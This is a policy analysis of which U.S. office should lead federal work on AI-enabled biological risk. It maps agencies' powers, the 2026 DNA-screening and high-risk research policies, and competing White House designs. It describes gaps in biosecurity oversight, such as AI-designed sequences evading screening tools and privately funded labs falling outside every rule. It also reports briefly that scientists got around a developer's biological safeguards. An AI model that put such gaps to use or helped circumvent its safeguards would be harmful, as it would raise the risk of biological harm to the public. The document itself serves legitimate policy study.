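# Who should lead the U.S. government's work on AI-enabled biological risk: placement and powers

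## What the lead would answer for, and who holds the powers today

AI-enabled biological risk is the amount by which artificial intelligence systems increase the chance or scale of biological harm, whether deliberate or accidental. The risk was already high without AI, and COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that there was no biological danger before AI. AI may add to the risk by giving more people access to expert knowledge and by producing designs that do not occur in nature.

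The health agencies, the Commerce Department, the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the White House each hold some power over biological harm, but no single official answers for the part that AI creates. Commissions, research groups and members of Congress have proposed naming a lead, one official or agency that would answer to the president and Congress for that risk. They disagree about where to put the lead, partly because they want it to do different jobs and partly because other agencies already hold many of the powers it would use.

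### From a model's answer to an outbreak

The path begins with two kinds of AI system. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and help with laboratory problems in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or propose molecules, genetic sequences or whole organisms. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former senior officials, says in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and that design tools can produce molecules that never existed in nature. The host of RAND's policy podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) noted that scientists had shown earlier that year that AI models can design entirely new viruses, though these infect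 bacteria, not humans.

At this stage, a government could test models for dangerous capabilities before release, require developers to report misuse, or restrict access to the most sensitive biological data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend all three.

A design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it. The next step is usually synthesis, in which a company prints the DNA or RNA to order and ships it, or a laboratory prints its own on a benchtop machine. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts the synthesis companies among the few chokepoints between knowing how to make an agent and being able to make it. A government could require synthesis screening at this step, which means checking each order and customer before delivery.

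Screening has known weak points. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would miss. According to ChinaTalk, about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so a buyer whom American firms turn away may find a seller abroad. However, Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers would have a commercial reason to adopt screening without any treaty if access to the U.S. market depended on it.

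The next step is laboratory work, which requires equipment, materials and hands-on skill. Automated "cloud" laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers with little human involvement, may reduce the need for that skill. A government could license the possession of listed pathogens, inspect laboratories, attach safety conditions to research grants, and apply the same conditions to cloud laboratories.

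If prevention fails, the work passes to people who may never have dealt with an AI company. Public health agencies have to detect the outbreak by testing patients, sampling wastewater and sequencing genetic material. Investigators have to determine whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate. Hospitals, drug makers and emergency officials then have to supply protective equipment, tests, treatments and vaccines. AI changes this work too, because a biological agent designed by a model may not resemble anything in the reference libraries.

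Much of the path therefore lies outside AI policy as usually understood. If the lead had authority only over models, it would answer for outcomes that depend on DNA suppliers, laboratories and hospitals. Extending its authority to the whole path would mean taking on duties that several large departments now perform.

### How large the added risk is

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct public test of how much chatbots help people do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and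 the other 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance.

The AI group tended to do better on other measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest drop in success to a more than twofold gain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

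The trial cannot settle the matter either way. Its designers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so participants may have had more help than an ordinary user would get. Participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory stocked with materials, which spared them some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The models date from mid-2025 and are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

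The developers' own classifications suggest more reason for concern. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of safeguards, intended for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology. Both companies called the step a precaution, and neither claimed to have proof that its model had crossed the threshold. These classifications are compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because a model could have a small average effect on novices even if its developer cannot rule out that it would seriously help a few users.

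In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still counted biology among the gravest dangers. The Congressional Research Service notes that OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers biological risk alongside cyber offense, manipulation and loss of control, and that Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 lists biological weapons among four categories of catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, but it did not claim they meant harm. The companies are judging their own products, and outsiders have only begun to check those judgments. The testing group SecureBio, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, described its review of the biological and chemical section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as the first of its kind.

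Physical barriers remain between a model's output and a working agent. The Congressional Research Service stresses that someone has to synthesize and test an AI-generated design before anyone can know whether it does anything, and many designs may prove worthless. In August 2026, UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, reported that specialists still saw a significant barrier between digital tools and living systems. That barrier may weaken. A lead setting policy on this evidence would need newer measurements, both for novices and for people with some scientific training.

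### Who holds which power in December 2026

Congress has passed no single law on biosafety and biosecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls listed pathogens and toxins, carries enforceable legal penalties, and no federal statute creates broad regulatory powers over AI. The rest of the oversight is a mixture of guidance, grant conditions and self-governance. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that argues for consolidating these functions, compares the arrangement to searching under a streetlight, because each program recognizes only the dangers that its existing tools can address.

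The White House issued the newest piece, the synthesis screening policy, on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after its deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* credits the policy with real verification and penalties but faults it for covering only buyers who take federal research money.

| Power and holder | What it reaches | What it misses | Basis |
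|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules (CDC and the Department of Agriculture) | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, in public and private laboratories | Agents outside the list, including new designs | Statute |
| NIH Guidelines (National Institutes of Health) | Biosafety of work with engineered or synthetic genetic material at institutions with federal funding | Research at institutions without it, and much non-health biotechnology, as the Federation of American Scientists notes | Grant condition |
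| High-risk research policy of July 2026 (White House and funding agencies) | Funding proposals to make or modify agents through "dangerous gain-of-function" work, including work that began with a computer design | Purely computational research, unless a country or other entity of concern takes part | President's order |
| Synthesis screening policy of November 2026 (White House, NIST, FBI) | DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers that recipients of federal life-science money buy; full force from October 2027 | Private buyers, and suppliers that serve only them | President's order and grant condition |
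| Export controls (Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security) | Transfers abroad of controlled goods, software and technology | Dangers that involve no export | Statute |
| Model testing (CAISI, the AI-testing center within NIST) | Models that developers choose to submit | Models they withhold; CAISI cannot block a release | Voluntary agreement |
| Law enforcement (Justice Department and FBI) | Biological agents that someone makes or holds as weapons; reports of suspicious DNA orders | Risky research with a peaceful purpose | Statute |
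| Intelligence (CIA, NSA and others) | Foreign weapons programs and hostile groups | Rules for domestic laboratories and AI companies | Statute and president's orders |
| Emergency response (HHS, including CDC and the preparedness office, ASPR) | Outbreaks in progress: emergency declarations, tests, drugs, vaccines | The model, synthesis and laboratory steps | Statute |

The widest gap is in privately funded research. A company that pays for its own research on an unlisted organism and buys DNA from a supplier with no federally funded customers can stay outside the select agent rules, the NIH Guidelines, the research policy and the screening policy all at once. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya described the July policy as resting on the principle that the whole biomedical research enterprise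 must assess and monitor risks. The policy's review process is narrower than that, since it takes place before agencies award taxpayer money. The president had also told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to prepare a strategy for certain research without federal funding, but OSTP had not published one when Sherwood-Randall and colleagues finished their work in July 2026.

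No binding federal rule covers the AI models at the start of the path. The July research policy does not regulate most computational work, and the November screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but not on developers of AI models or design tools. Government testing of models therefore depends on the developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the government since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models to CAISI before release, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports.

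President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a second voluntary channel through which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its public release. It does little for biology. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that the order defines the models it covers by their hacking ability, and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the testing framework in August but had still not released it in September.

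The Federation of American Scientists describes U.S. implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, as focused on state actors and intentions. The federal criminal statute that carries out the treaty also applies to private individuals, but it depends on whether a person has a peaceful purpose. It therefore gives the FBI no say over a careless experiment or an AI model that gives users dangerous information. The FBI will learn more than it used to, because the November policy requires approved screening services to report flagged DNA orders to federal authorities such as the Bureau.

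The intelligence agencies can share what they know about foreign programs, but they don't write rules for American laboratories or AI companies. Much of what the government learns about new models comes from their developers. OpenAI gave the White House and about six agencies a series of briefings on biological threats in 2026, according to UNN's summary of Washington Post reporting.

Unlike at the model step, many agencies have duties in detection and response, but their systems start working late. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues criticize public health systems for being built to document cases and react rather than to give early warning. On attribution, they point to FELIX, an intelligence research program that develops ways to detect signs of genetic engineering, and they want Congress to fund its conversion into a standing operation.

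### Coordinator, regulator and operating agency

Calls for "a lead" conflate three different jobs: coordinator, regulator and operating agency. A coordinator convenes the agencies, assigns tasks, sets deadlines and reviews progress. It may also hold budget review authority, the power to assess or reject what agencies plan to spend on a subject before the president's budget is final, but it cannot issue rules that bind companies. A regulator has statutory authority to write such rules and punish violations. An operating agency does the work itself, such as testing models, sequencing samples, investigating suspects or buying vaccines. It needs laboratories, staff and money more than authority over anyone else.

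The November screening policy is one measure that needs all these functions. The White House wrote the policy and set the dates. NIST will write technical standards and test the screening systems by trying to defeat them. The FBI will receive reports, and agencies that fund research can cut off violators. None of these bodies regulates the whole DNA market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that Congress direct the Commerce Department to issue binding rules for all suppliers within a year of enactment, while NIST keeps the testing. This would add a regulator without moving the coordinator's job.

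Each job addresses a different failure. If two agencies each assume that the other is watching cloud laboratories, a coordinator can fix that by calling a meeting and setting a deadline. If a private DNA supplier declines to screen its customers, coordination among agencies cannot compel it to, but a regulator could if its statute covered screening. Neither a coordinator nor a regulator would help much if the government lacked operating capacity, which here means people who can tell whether a new model is dangerous.

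Proposals that sound alike can therefore call for different bodies. The Federation of American Scientists says that White House leaders who spot a new biological danger have no single agency to task with it, and argues that "a development mandate, not just a coordination mandate, is essential." Its ideal institution would combine parts of all three jobs by identifying dangers, inventing and testing new methods of oversight, and seeing them through to use across the government. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would divide the jobs. A federal entity such as CAISI would set standards for testing AI models, a separate office would govern biological data, and a dedicated team at HHS would coordinate across the government. Both proposals call for stronger leadership, but they would require different bills.

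### Powers from statute and powers from a president's order

A statute can bind private people directly, set penalties, create an agency and authorize its spending, and it lasts until Congress changes it. A president's order tells executive branch officials how to use the powers and money that Congress or the Constitution has already given the president and the agencies, and the next president can withdraw it without Congress.

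Executive orders can be short-lived. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of powerful dual-use AI models to report on their training and testing. Its authority over private companies came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defense. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. OSTP issued its first screening framework in April 2024, and a new order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace it. ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still carries a notice that a successor will follow.

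The need to work through existing powers also shaped the rules in the table. A president can attach conditions to grants because Congress has let agencies decide how to award them. He has no comparable power over a company that takes no federal money, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that extending the screening safeguards to all laboratories would probably take legislation. The June 2026 order on AI models explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing or approval before release, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

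An order can still be enforceable when it relies on a statute. The November screening policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violator can lose funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against a whole university. But a later administration may revise the policy, and NIST's duties under it depend on available funds.

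Statutes are slow to pass, and one that names its subject too narrowly can go out of date while still in force, which is the usual complaint about the select agent list. The two bills that would extend screening to the whole market, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, had not become law by November 2026. A lead created by order could start work within weeks, with whatever powers its host agency already had. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff asked OSTP what additional statutory authority, if any, it needed from Congress to make DNA synthesis safer (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

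## The case for leaving responsibility divided among agencies

Under a divided system, each agency keeps the part of AI-enabled biological risk that it already handles, and no one is responsible for the whole. When a gap appears, the president or Congress gives the missing duty to an existing agency. The United States has this system now, and no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reports.

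Few people campaign for this arrangement as such. The case for it comes mostly from what officials, scientists and lawyers say about particular rules.

### Why a single lead might not help

Preventing and detecting an AI-enabled outbreak requires people with very different training. Testing a language model takes machine-learning engineers and biologists who know which answers would matter. Checking a DNA order takes people who can tell what a sequence does. Inspecting a laboratory, questioning a suspect and reading wastewater data each require different skills. A new lead could not hire all these people, so it would still rely on the agencies that employ them, and decisions would pass through one more office.

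NIST, for example, has built up experience by keeping a task. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) drew on existing HHS guidance and gave NIST a supporting role. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST also works with outside partners to improve DNA screening standards and look for ways to reduce the risks of AI design tools. When the White House needed technical standards and test protocols for its November 2026 policy, it could turn to NIST, which already knew the subject.

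Existing powers are also available immediately, as grant conditions and the False Claims Act were for the November policy. A new lead with authority over private companies, by contrast, would need an act of Congress. Where existing powers fall short, Congress can add a new one without creating or moving an office. Nextgov reported that in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA orders. An existing department could enforce that requirement. The Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require the Commerce Department and OSTP to act on screening, according to ChinaTalk.

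This argument is stronger on how quickly agencies can act than on how much research they can cover. According to the July 2026 research policy itself, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all the research it calls dangerous (quoted by the law firm Jones Day, 2026).

Reorganization would also take time away from the work, because officials would have to move staff, budgets and contracts and settle who reports to whom. Since January 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, broader reorganizations have broken up the parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that dealt with biological threats. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security think tank, concluded that program cuts and agency reorganizations in that period had together restricted or eliminated key programs. Those changes came with budget cuts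 and were not meant to create a lead, so they are weak evidence of the harm a well-funded consolidation would do. Still, they suggest that small specialist teams are easy to lose when the institutions around them change.

Some people favor waiting because they are unsure how large the risk is. At a 2024 event covered in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, argued that governments needed to understand what biological AI models can do before regulating them. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought governments should listen to what developers expected of the next generation of models. Developers have since put their newest models under stricter biological safeguards, which weakens the case for waiting on the ground that the risk may be small.

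A narrower argument for waiting, which has held up better, is that nobody yet knows which step on the path will add the most danger. The lead should understand frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, if that step is chatbots, but needs to understand biology first if it is design tools or automated laboratories. If Congress acts now, it could put the job in the wrong place and then find it hard to move. A pending bill, S. 4363, could provide some of the missing information by having the next federal biodefense threat assessment examine engineering biology and ways to modernize the government's authorities.

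However, waiting helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "the ultimate fears are a ways out" and that the country has lead time to prepare. When responsibility is divided among agencies, it is unclear who should do that work.

Many scientists also fear that regulators will hold back useful research. An agency whose only job is preventing biological disasters would have little reason to consider the vaccine or treatment that a forbidden experiment might have produced, whereas the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has to consider both the risks and the benefits. Critics can reply that an agency that funds research has an interest in finding it safe. A single powerful regulator would give companies only one agency to influence. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes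 to steer the body that regulates it, among the challenges for screening policy.

Dividing responsibility also provides some insurance if one office fails to act. The White House left its screening policy unfinished in 2025 and 2026, but the select agent rules and export controls stayed in force because they rest on statutes that other agencies administer. This insurance works only where agencies' duties overlap, and they mostly do not overlap in privately funded research on unlisted organisms.

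### How the administration divides the work

The Trump administration has spread the work across several documents. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could open new ways to synthesize harmful pathogens and recommended three biosecurity measures. First, institutions with federal research funding would have to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. Second, OSTP would bring government and industry together so that suppliers could share information about suspicious customers. Third, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI-testing center, would work with national security agencies and research institutions to build and update tests of AI models for security risks. The plan named no agency to lead the first measure and set no deadlines for any of the three.

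The executive order of May 5, 2025 on the safety and security of biological research gave the director of OSTP the lead in writing the new rules, in coordination with the president's national security adviser and in consultation with other agencies. OSTP had 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework, 120 days to do the same for the policy on high-risk research, and 180 days to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal funding. Agencies that pay for research would then enforce the rules through their grants.

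The high-risk research policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the administration published it on July 28, almost eleven months late. It sorts dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, into seven categories. Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the group Biosafety Now, that the ban extends to creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules. Experiments that could turn out to be dangerous but fit no clear category go to case-by-case review. According to the essay, the scientist who runs a project carries the heaviest responsibility, but research institutions and all federal agencies must also comply.

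The policy directs OSTP to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including research done entirely on computers. Nextgov quotes no power for the group beyond monitoring. According to Jones Day, an interagency working group will also explore new regulations and legislation for potentially dangerous research, including privately funded research. Both assignments are typical of a divided system, in which agencies meet and share information, but any new rule has to come from elsewhere.

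In August 2026 Politico reported another joint effort, a White House initiative involving the president's cybersecurity office and a top HHS official. The Philadelphia Inquirer's one-sentence summary of the report doesn't mention a leader, budget or powers. The pairing makes some sense, because the administration's interest in testing AI models grew out of alarm about hacking, while most of the government's capacity to respond to an outbreak is in HHS. But it leaves open which office would decide when the two disagree.

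The government therefore already has something like a coordinator in OSTP, which drafts policies, convenes groups and sets dates. But OSTP does this one document at a time, and neither the order nor the July policy makes its director responsible for AI-enabled biological risk as a whole.

### Harvard's divided design

Harvard's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes a more deliberate division of responsibility. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give different bodies responsibility for different stages, from prevention through detection and attribution to response. They would also give a statutory basis to many of the tasks that agencies now perform through voluntary agreements or grant conditions.

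They want binding federal rules for AI models above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. CAISI or a similar body would set the testing standards, and developers would have to keep watching for misuse after release. The government would punish bad practice and reward good practice with tax credits, preference in federal purchasing, protection from some lawsuits and early access to federal test facilities.

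A separate federal office would oversee biological data and access to it, and AI developers would have to disclose more about the biological data they train on. In the detection stage, the HHS coordinating team could use flexible contracting powers to test and deploy new monitoring technology quickly. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would pay for monitoring over several years and automatically release emergency money when certain triggers were met.

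This design answers the common complaint that divided responsibility leaves tasks that no agency is responsible for. It assigns model standards, data and monitoring each to an agency. For DNA synthesis and laboratory safety, it calls for mandatory screening and a single statute on high-risk research, but the report's summary of its main recommendations names no agency to enforce either. Congress would still have to choose a regulator for these two areas, where the present gaps are widest.

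Coordination between the agencies is harder to design. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues themselves urge the government to treat the risks from AI models, design tools and automated laboratories as one interacting system. Their proposed thresholds would cover models and automated laboratories that are dangerous in combination even if neither is dangerous alone. To apply those thresholds, an official would have to assess a model and a laboratory together. Neither a standards body that sees only models nor an inspector who sees only laboratories could do this. The agencies could form a joint panel, but someone would have to run it and settle disagreements.

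Proposals for managing biological data already illustrate how agencies' claims can overlap. A pending Senate bill, S. 4069, would direct NIST to set definitions and standards for making biological datasets ready for use in AI. In September 2026, members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, and their allies introduced two more pairs of bills. One pair would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, oversee the security of genetic data systems, as described in the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The other would give DHS 45 days to develop and carry out a plan for protecting biotechnology as critical infrastructure within the existing industry sectors.

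Preparing data for AI, protecting it from theft and deciding who may see it are different jobs, and different agencies could reasonably do them. But the jobs conflict, because data that is easy to feed into a model is also easy to misuse. The office proposed in the Harvard report might want to restrict a dataset that NIST had prepared for developers. Congress could enact all the bills and the Harvard report's proposals without giving anyone the authority to settle such a conflict.

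### The late screening policy

The revised DNA screening policy is a test of whether divided responsibility slows the government down. It was due in early August 2025 and came out fifteen months late, in November 2026. Its requirements now phase in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

The delay left the old framework in doubt while its replacement was pending, and suppliers had to prepare for a change in the federal screening standard without knowing what the government would expect. From October 13, 2026, the standard was to depend on what a sequence does instead of whether it resembles known dangerous sequences. Eleven days before that date, the guidance meant to make the change workable had not been issued, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

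In August 2026 a White House official told the Washington Post that the administration was strengthening the Biden-era policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited, and had been developing policy for over a year, including in the AI Action Plan. The final text partly supports this explanation. The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Under the new policy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, NIST tests suppliers and screening tools, and benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized. A stricter policy would take longer to write, but that does not easily account for fifteen months. The official did not answer questions about the loss of White House biosecurity staff.

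A simpler explanation, from ChinaTalk, is that the administration largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity after it set the old framework aside. Officials paid attention again in 2026, when new models proved able to break into computer networks and the risks of frontier AI began to look less theoretical.

There is some evidence that divided responsibility played a part. The policy needed work from NIST, the FBI and every agency that funds life science, and any of them might have held up a draft. A scientist who worked on biotechnology in the first Trump administration and under Biden told the Post that the federal government was not taking a leading role in coordinating its response to the technology.

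The order did, however, give OSTP the lead and a deadline. Outside groups knew where to send their advice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) reached the office before that deadline. OSTP had also finished a similar task nearly on time when responsibility was just as divided. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 gave it 180 days to write the original framework in consultation with a long list of departments, and it published the framework on April 29, 2024, two days late. The 2024 framework was less demanding, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that involving many agencies does not by itself cause a delay of more than a year.

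The high-risk research policy came from the same office under the same order and also ran most of a year late, although it depended more on NIH and other funders than on NIST and the FBI. The delays therefore seem more likely to have come from a shortage of people and attention at the White House than from a dispute among the agencies. The screening policy was eventually finished without consolidation, and it left the work divided. None of this evidence comes from inside the drafting process, however, so an unreported dispute between agencies could still explain the delays.

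If that reading is right, naming a lead was not enough, since OSTP led this policy and still missed its deadline. A lead with its own permanent staff and a duty to explain the delay to Congress might have helped.

Divided responsibility may do more harm now that the policy exists. According to 王, the White House has given NIST most of the technical work without enough money to do it. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but warned that NIST has much to do in little time with uncertain funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to give biosafety officers at research institutions much more work. The office that wrote the requirements does not run the laboratories or control the budgets needed to meet them. If NIST has not verified enough screening tools by October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, researchers with federal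 grants could have few approved suppliers.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins argues that screening is necessary but is only one of many measures, and that the government should also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her point fits the case for leaving specialized work with specialized agencies. But in the divided system, no biosecurity official is responsible for deciding whether the next dollar should go to NIST's screening tests or to a hospital's emergency stores.

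## The case for an office in the White House

Supporters of a White House lead would give that spending decision to an official who works beside the president and the budget office. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense argues that only the White House can direct all the agencies involved, because no department can give orders to another. In *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the commission counted 15 departments, nine independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution with biodefense duties.

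### Why supporters want the lead close to the president

Suppose CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI-testing center, finds that a new model could help a user design a biological agent that hospitals' existing tests would miss. Commerce could warn the developer, but it could not direct HHS to prepare a new test, the FBI to look for related DNA orders, or the intelligence agencies to pursue a hostile group that might be using the model. The heads of those agencies answer to the president, not to the commerce secretary. A White House official could bring them together the same day, assign the work in the president's name, and report any refusal to the president.

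The same official could settle disputes, such as one between NIST and another office over access to a biological dataset. In NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former government official said that agencies sometimes struggle to coordinate on their own and that "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge."

The third argument concerns budgets. Each department sends its spending request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget. A department weighs its biodefense programs against everything else it does, and has no reason to ask whether another department could use the money better. A 2020 law requires OMB to add up federal biodefense spending every year. OMB's first analysis, in January 2023, found about $12 billion in fiscal year 2022 across 16 departments and agencies.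 According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, OMB did not break the total down by department or match it to the duties that the national biodefense strategy assigns. The commission believes a unified budget would have exposed gaps and duplication sooner.

The commission's claim about authority is true of the president but less true of the president's staff. Congress has given many powers to particular officials. The HHS secretary, for instance, declares public health emergencies, and no White House aide can do so. An aide can pass on the president's wishes, and a secretary, whom the president can fire, has good reason to follow them. If the president takes little interest in the subject, the aide can only try to persuade the secretary.

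### Three designs

Supporters have proposed at least three versions of the office. They differ in the lead's seniority and power over budgets, and in how much of the job concerns biological risk.

| | National Security Advisor as lead (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense) | White House Office of Biopreparedness (Center for Strategic and International Studies) | National Biotechnology Coordination Office (House amendment) |
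|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2024 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Rank | The president's chief security aide, with a new deputy for daily work | Senior directorate on the National Security Council (NSC) staff | Director of a separate office and the president's principal adviser on biotechnology |
| Senate confirmation | None proposed | None proposed | None required in the text |
| Budget role | Guides agencies' requests and works with OMB on a single biodefense budget | "Budget integration authority" over federal biopreparedness programs | May advise OMB on tracking and adjusting agency spending |
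| Legal basis | Amendment to the National Security Act of 1947 | Action by Congress and the executive branch; a president could set up an NSC directorate alone | New statute |

The commission's design puts the lead highest. The National Security Advisor would set priorities for federal biodefense, hold a national exercise at least once a year and issue a government-wide review of the response after each large biological event. Every four years the advisor would review all the departments and agencies involved and send Congress an updated strategy. Congress would write the NSC's biodefense directorate into law so that a president could not simply close it. One senior OMB official would manage the whole biodefense budget.

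The drawback of such a high rank is that the National Security Advisor has little time for any one subject. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Marco Rubio as both National Security Advisor and secretary of state. In practice the new deputy would do the job, so the design depends on how much of the advisor's authority the deputy could use. Other White House offices would also keep some of the work. OSTP would coordinate long-range research, the National Economic Council would handle the biotechnology economy, and the existing pandemic office would take on recovery as well as response.

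The second design comes from a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Eight Commonsense Actions on Biosafety and Biosecurity*, by an earlier CSIS group, had asked for clearer policy leadership within the White House. In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (2026), Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues proposed a specific office to provide that leadership. It would give Congress an integrated plan for biodefense investments, review the country's stock of drugs and vaccines every year, oversee a strategy for medical supply chains, and coordinate response and recovery.

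Friedrichs and colleagues compare the office's budget authority to that of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The comparison is ambitious, because the intelligence director is a Senate-confirmed official with statutory power to assemble a budget for many agencies. An NSC senior director ranks well below a cabinet secretary and, without a similar statute, could only ask OMB to side with the office.

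The new office would also have to decide which programs count as biodefense. Friedrichs and colleagues calculate that the president's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would cut $3.4 billion from about $30.3 billion of biodefense funding. Their starting figure is two and a half times the $12 billion that OMB reported for 2022. The years differ, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of biodefense. An official deciding whether hospital preparedness or a university grant belongs in the biodefense budget will meet resistance from the department that now controls the money.

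The CSIS design is less centralized for AI than its name suggests, because offices other than the NSC directorate would do most of the AI work. OSTP would work with the leading AI companies on safety practices. A new body at the Commerce Department would oversee biosafety and biosecurity, an idea Friedrichs and colleagues took from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). The NSC directorate would connect OSTP and the new body with the health and security agencies, and would coordinate work on the whole path from a model's answer to an outbreak.

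The third design began with the NSCEB, which in April 2025 recommended a National Biotechnology Coordination Office alongside its proposal for a single oversight body. In June 2026, Representative Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma, a member of the commission, wrote the office into an amendment she offered to a larger House bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bice, 2026) would have the president appoint a director within 180 days. The director would co-chair an interagency committee with two agency officials. After 20 years the office would shrink to a secretariat for the National Biotechnology Initiative, the wider federal program the amendment would create.

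This office would exist mainly to help American biotechnology grow. Biosafety and biosecurity are one of its eleven groups of functions, alongside commercialization, workforce training and lighter regulation of familiar products. Combining growth and safety would let the director hear early about new techniques and raise safety concerns before companies had built a business on them. It would also create a conflict of interest, because the director would have to report success in moving products to market and might treat a safety delay as a failure.

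The list of participants also fits biotechnology policy better than biological security. Bice names eight agencies, including Commerce, Defense, HHS and the National Science Foundation. The list omits the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department, which contains the FBI. A director who wanted to know whether anyone was trying to misuse a new design tool would have to ask agencies outside the committee.

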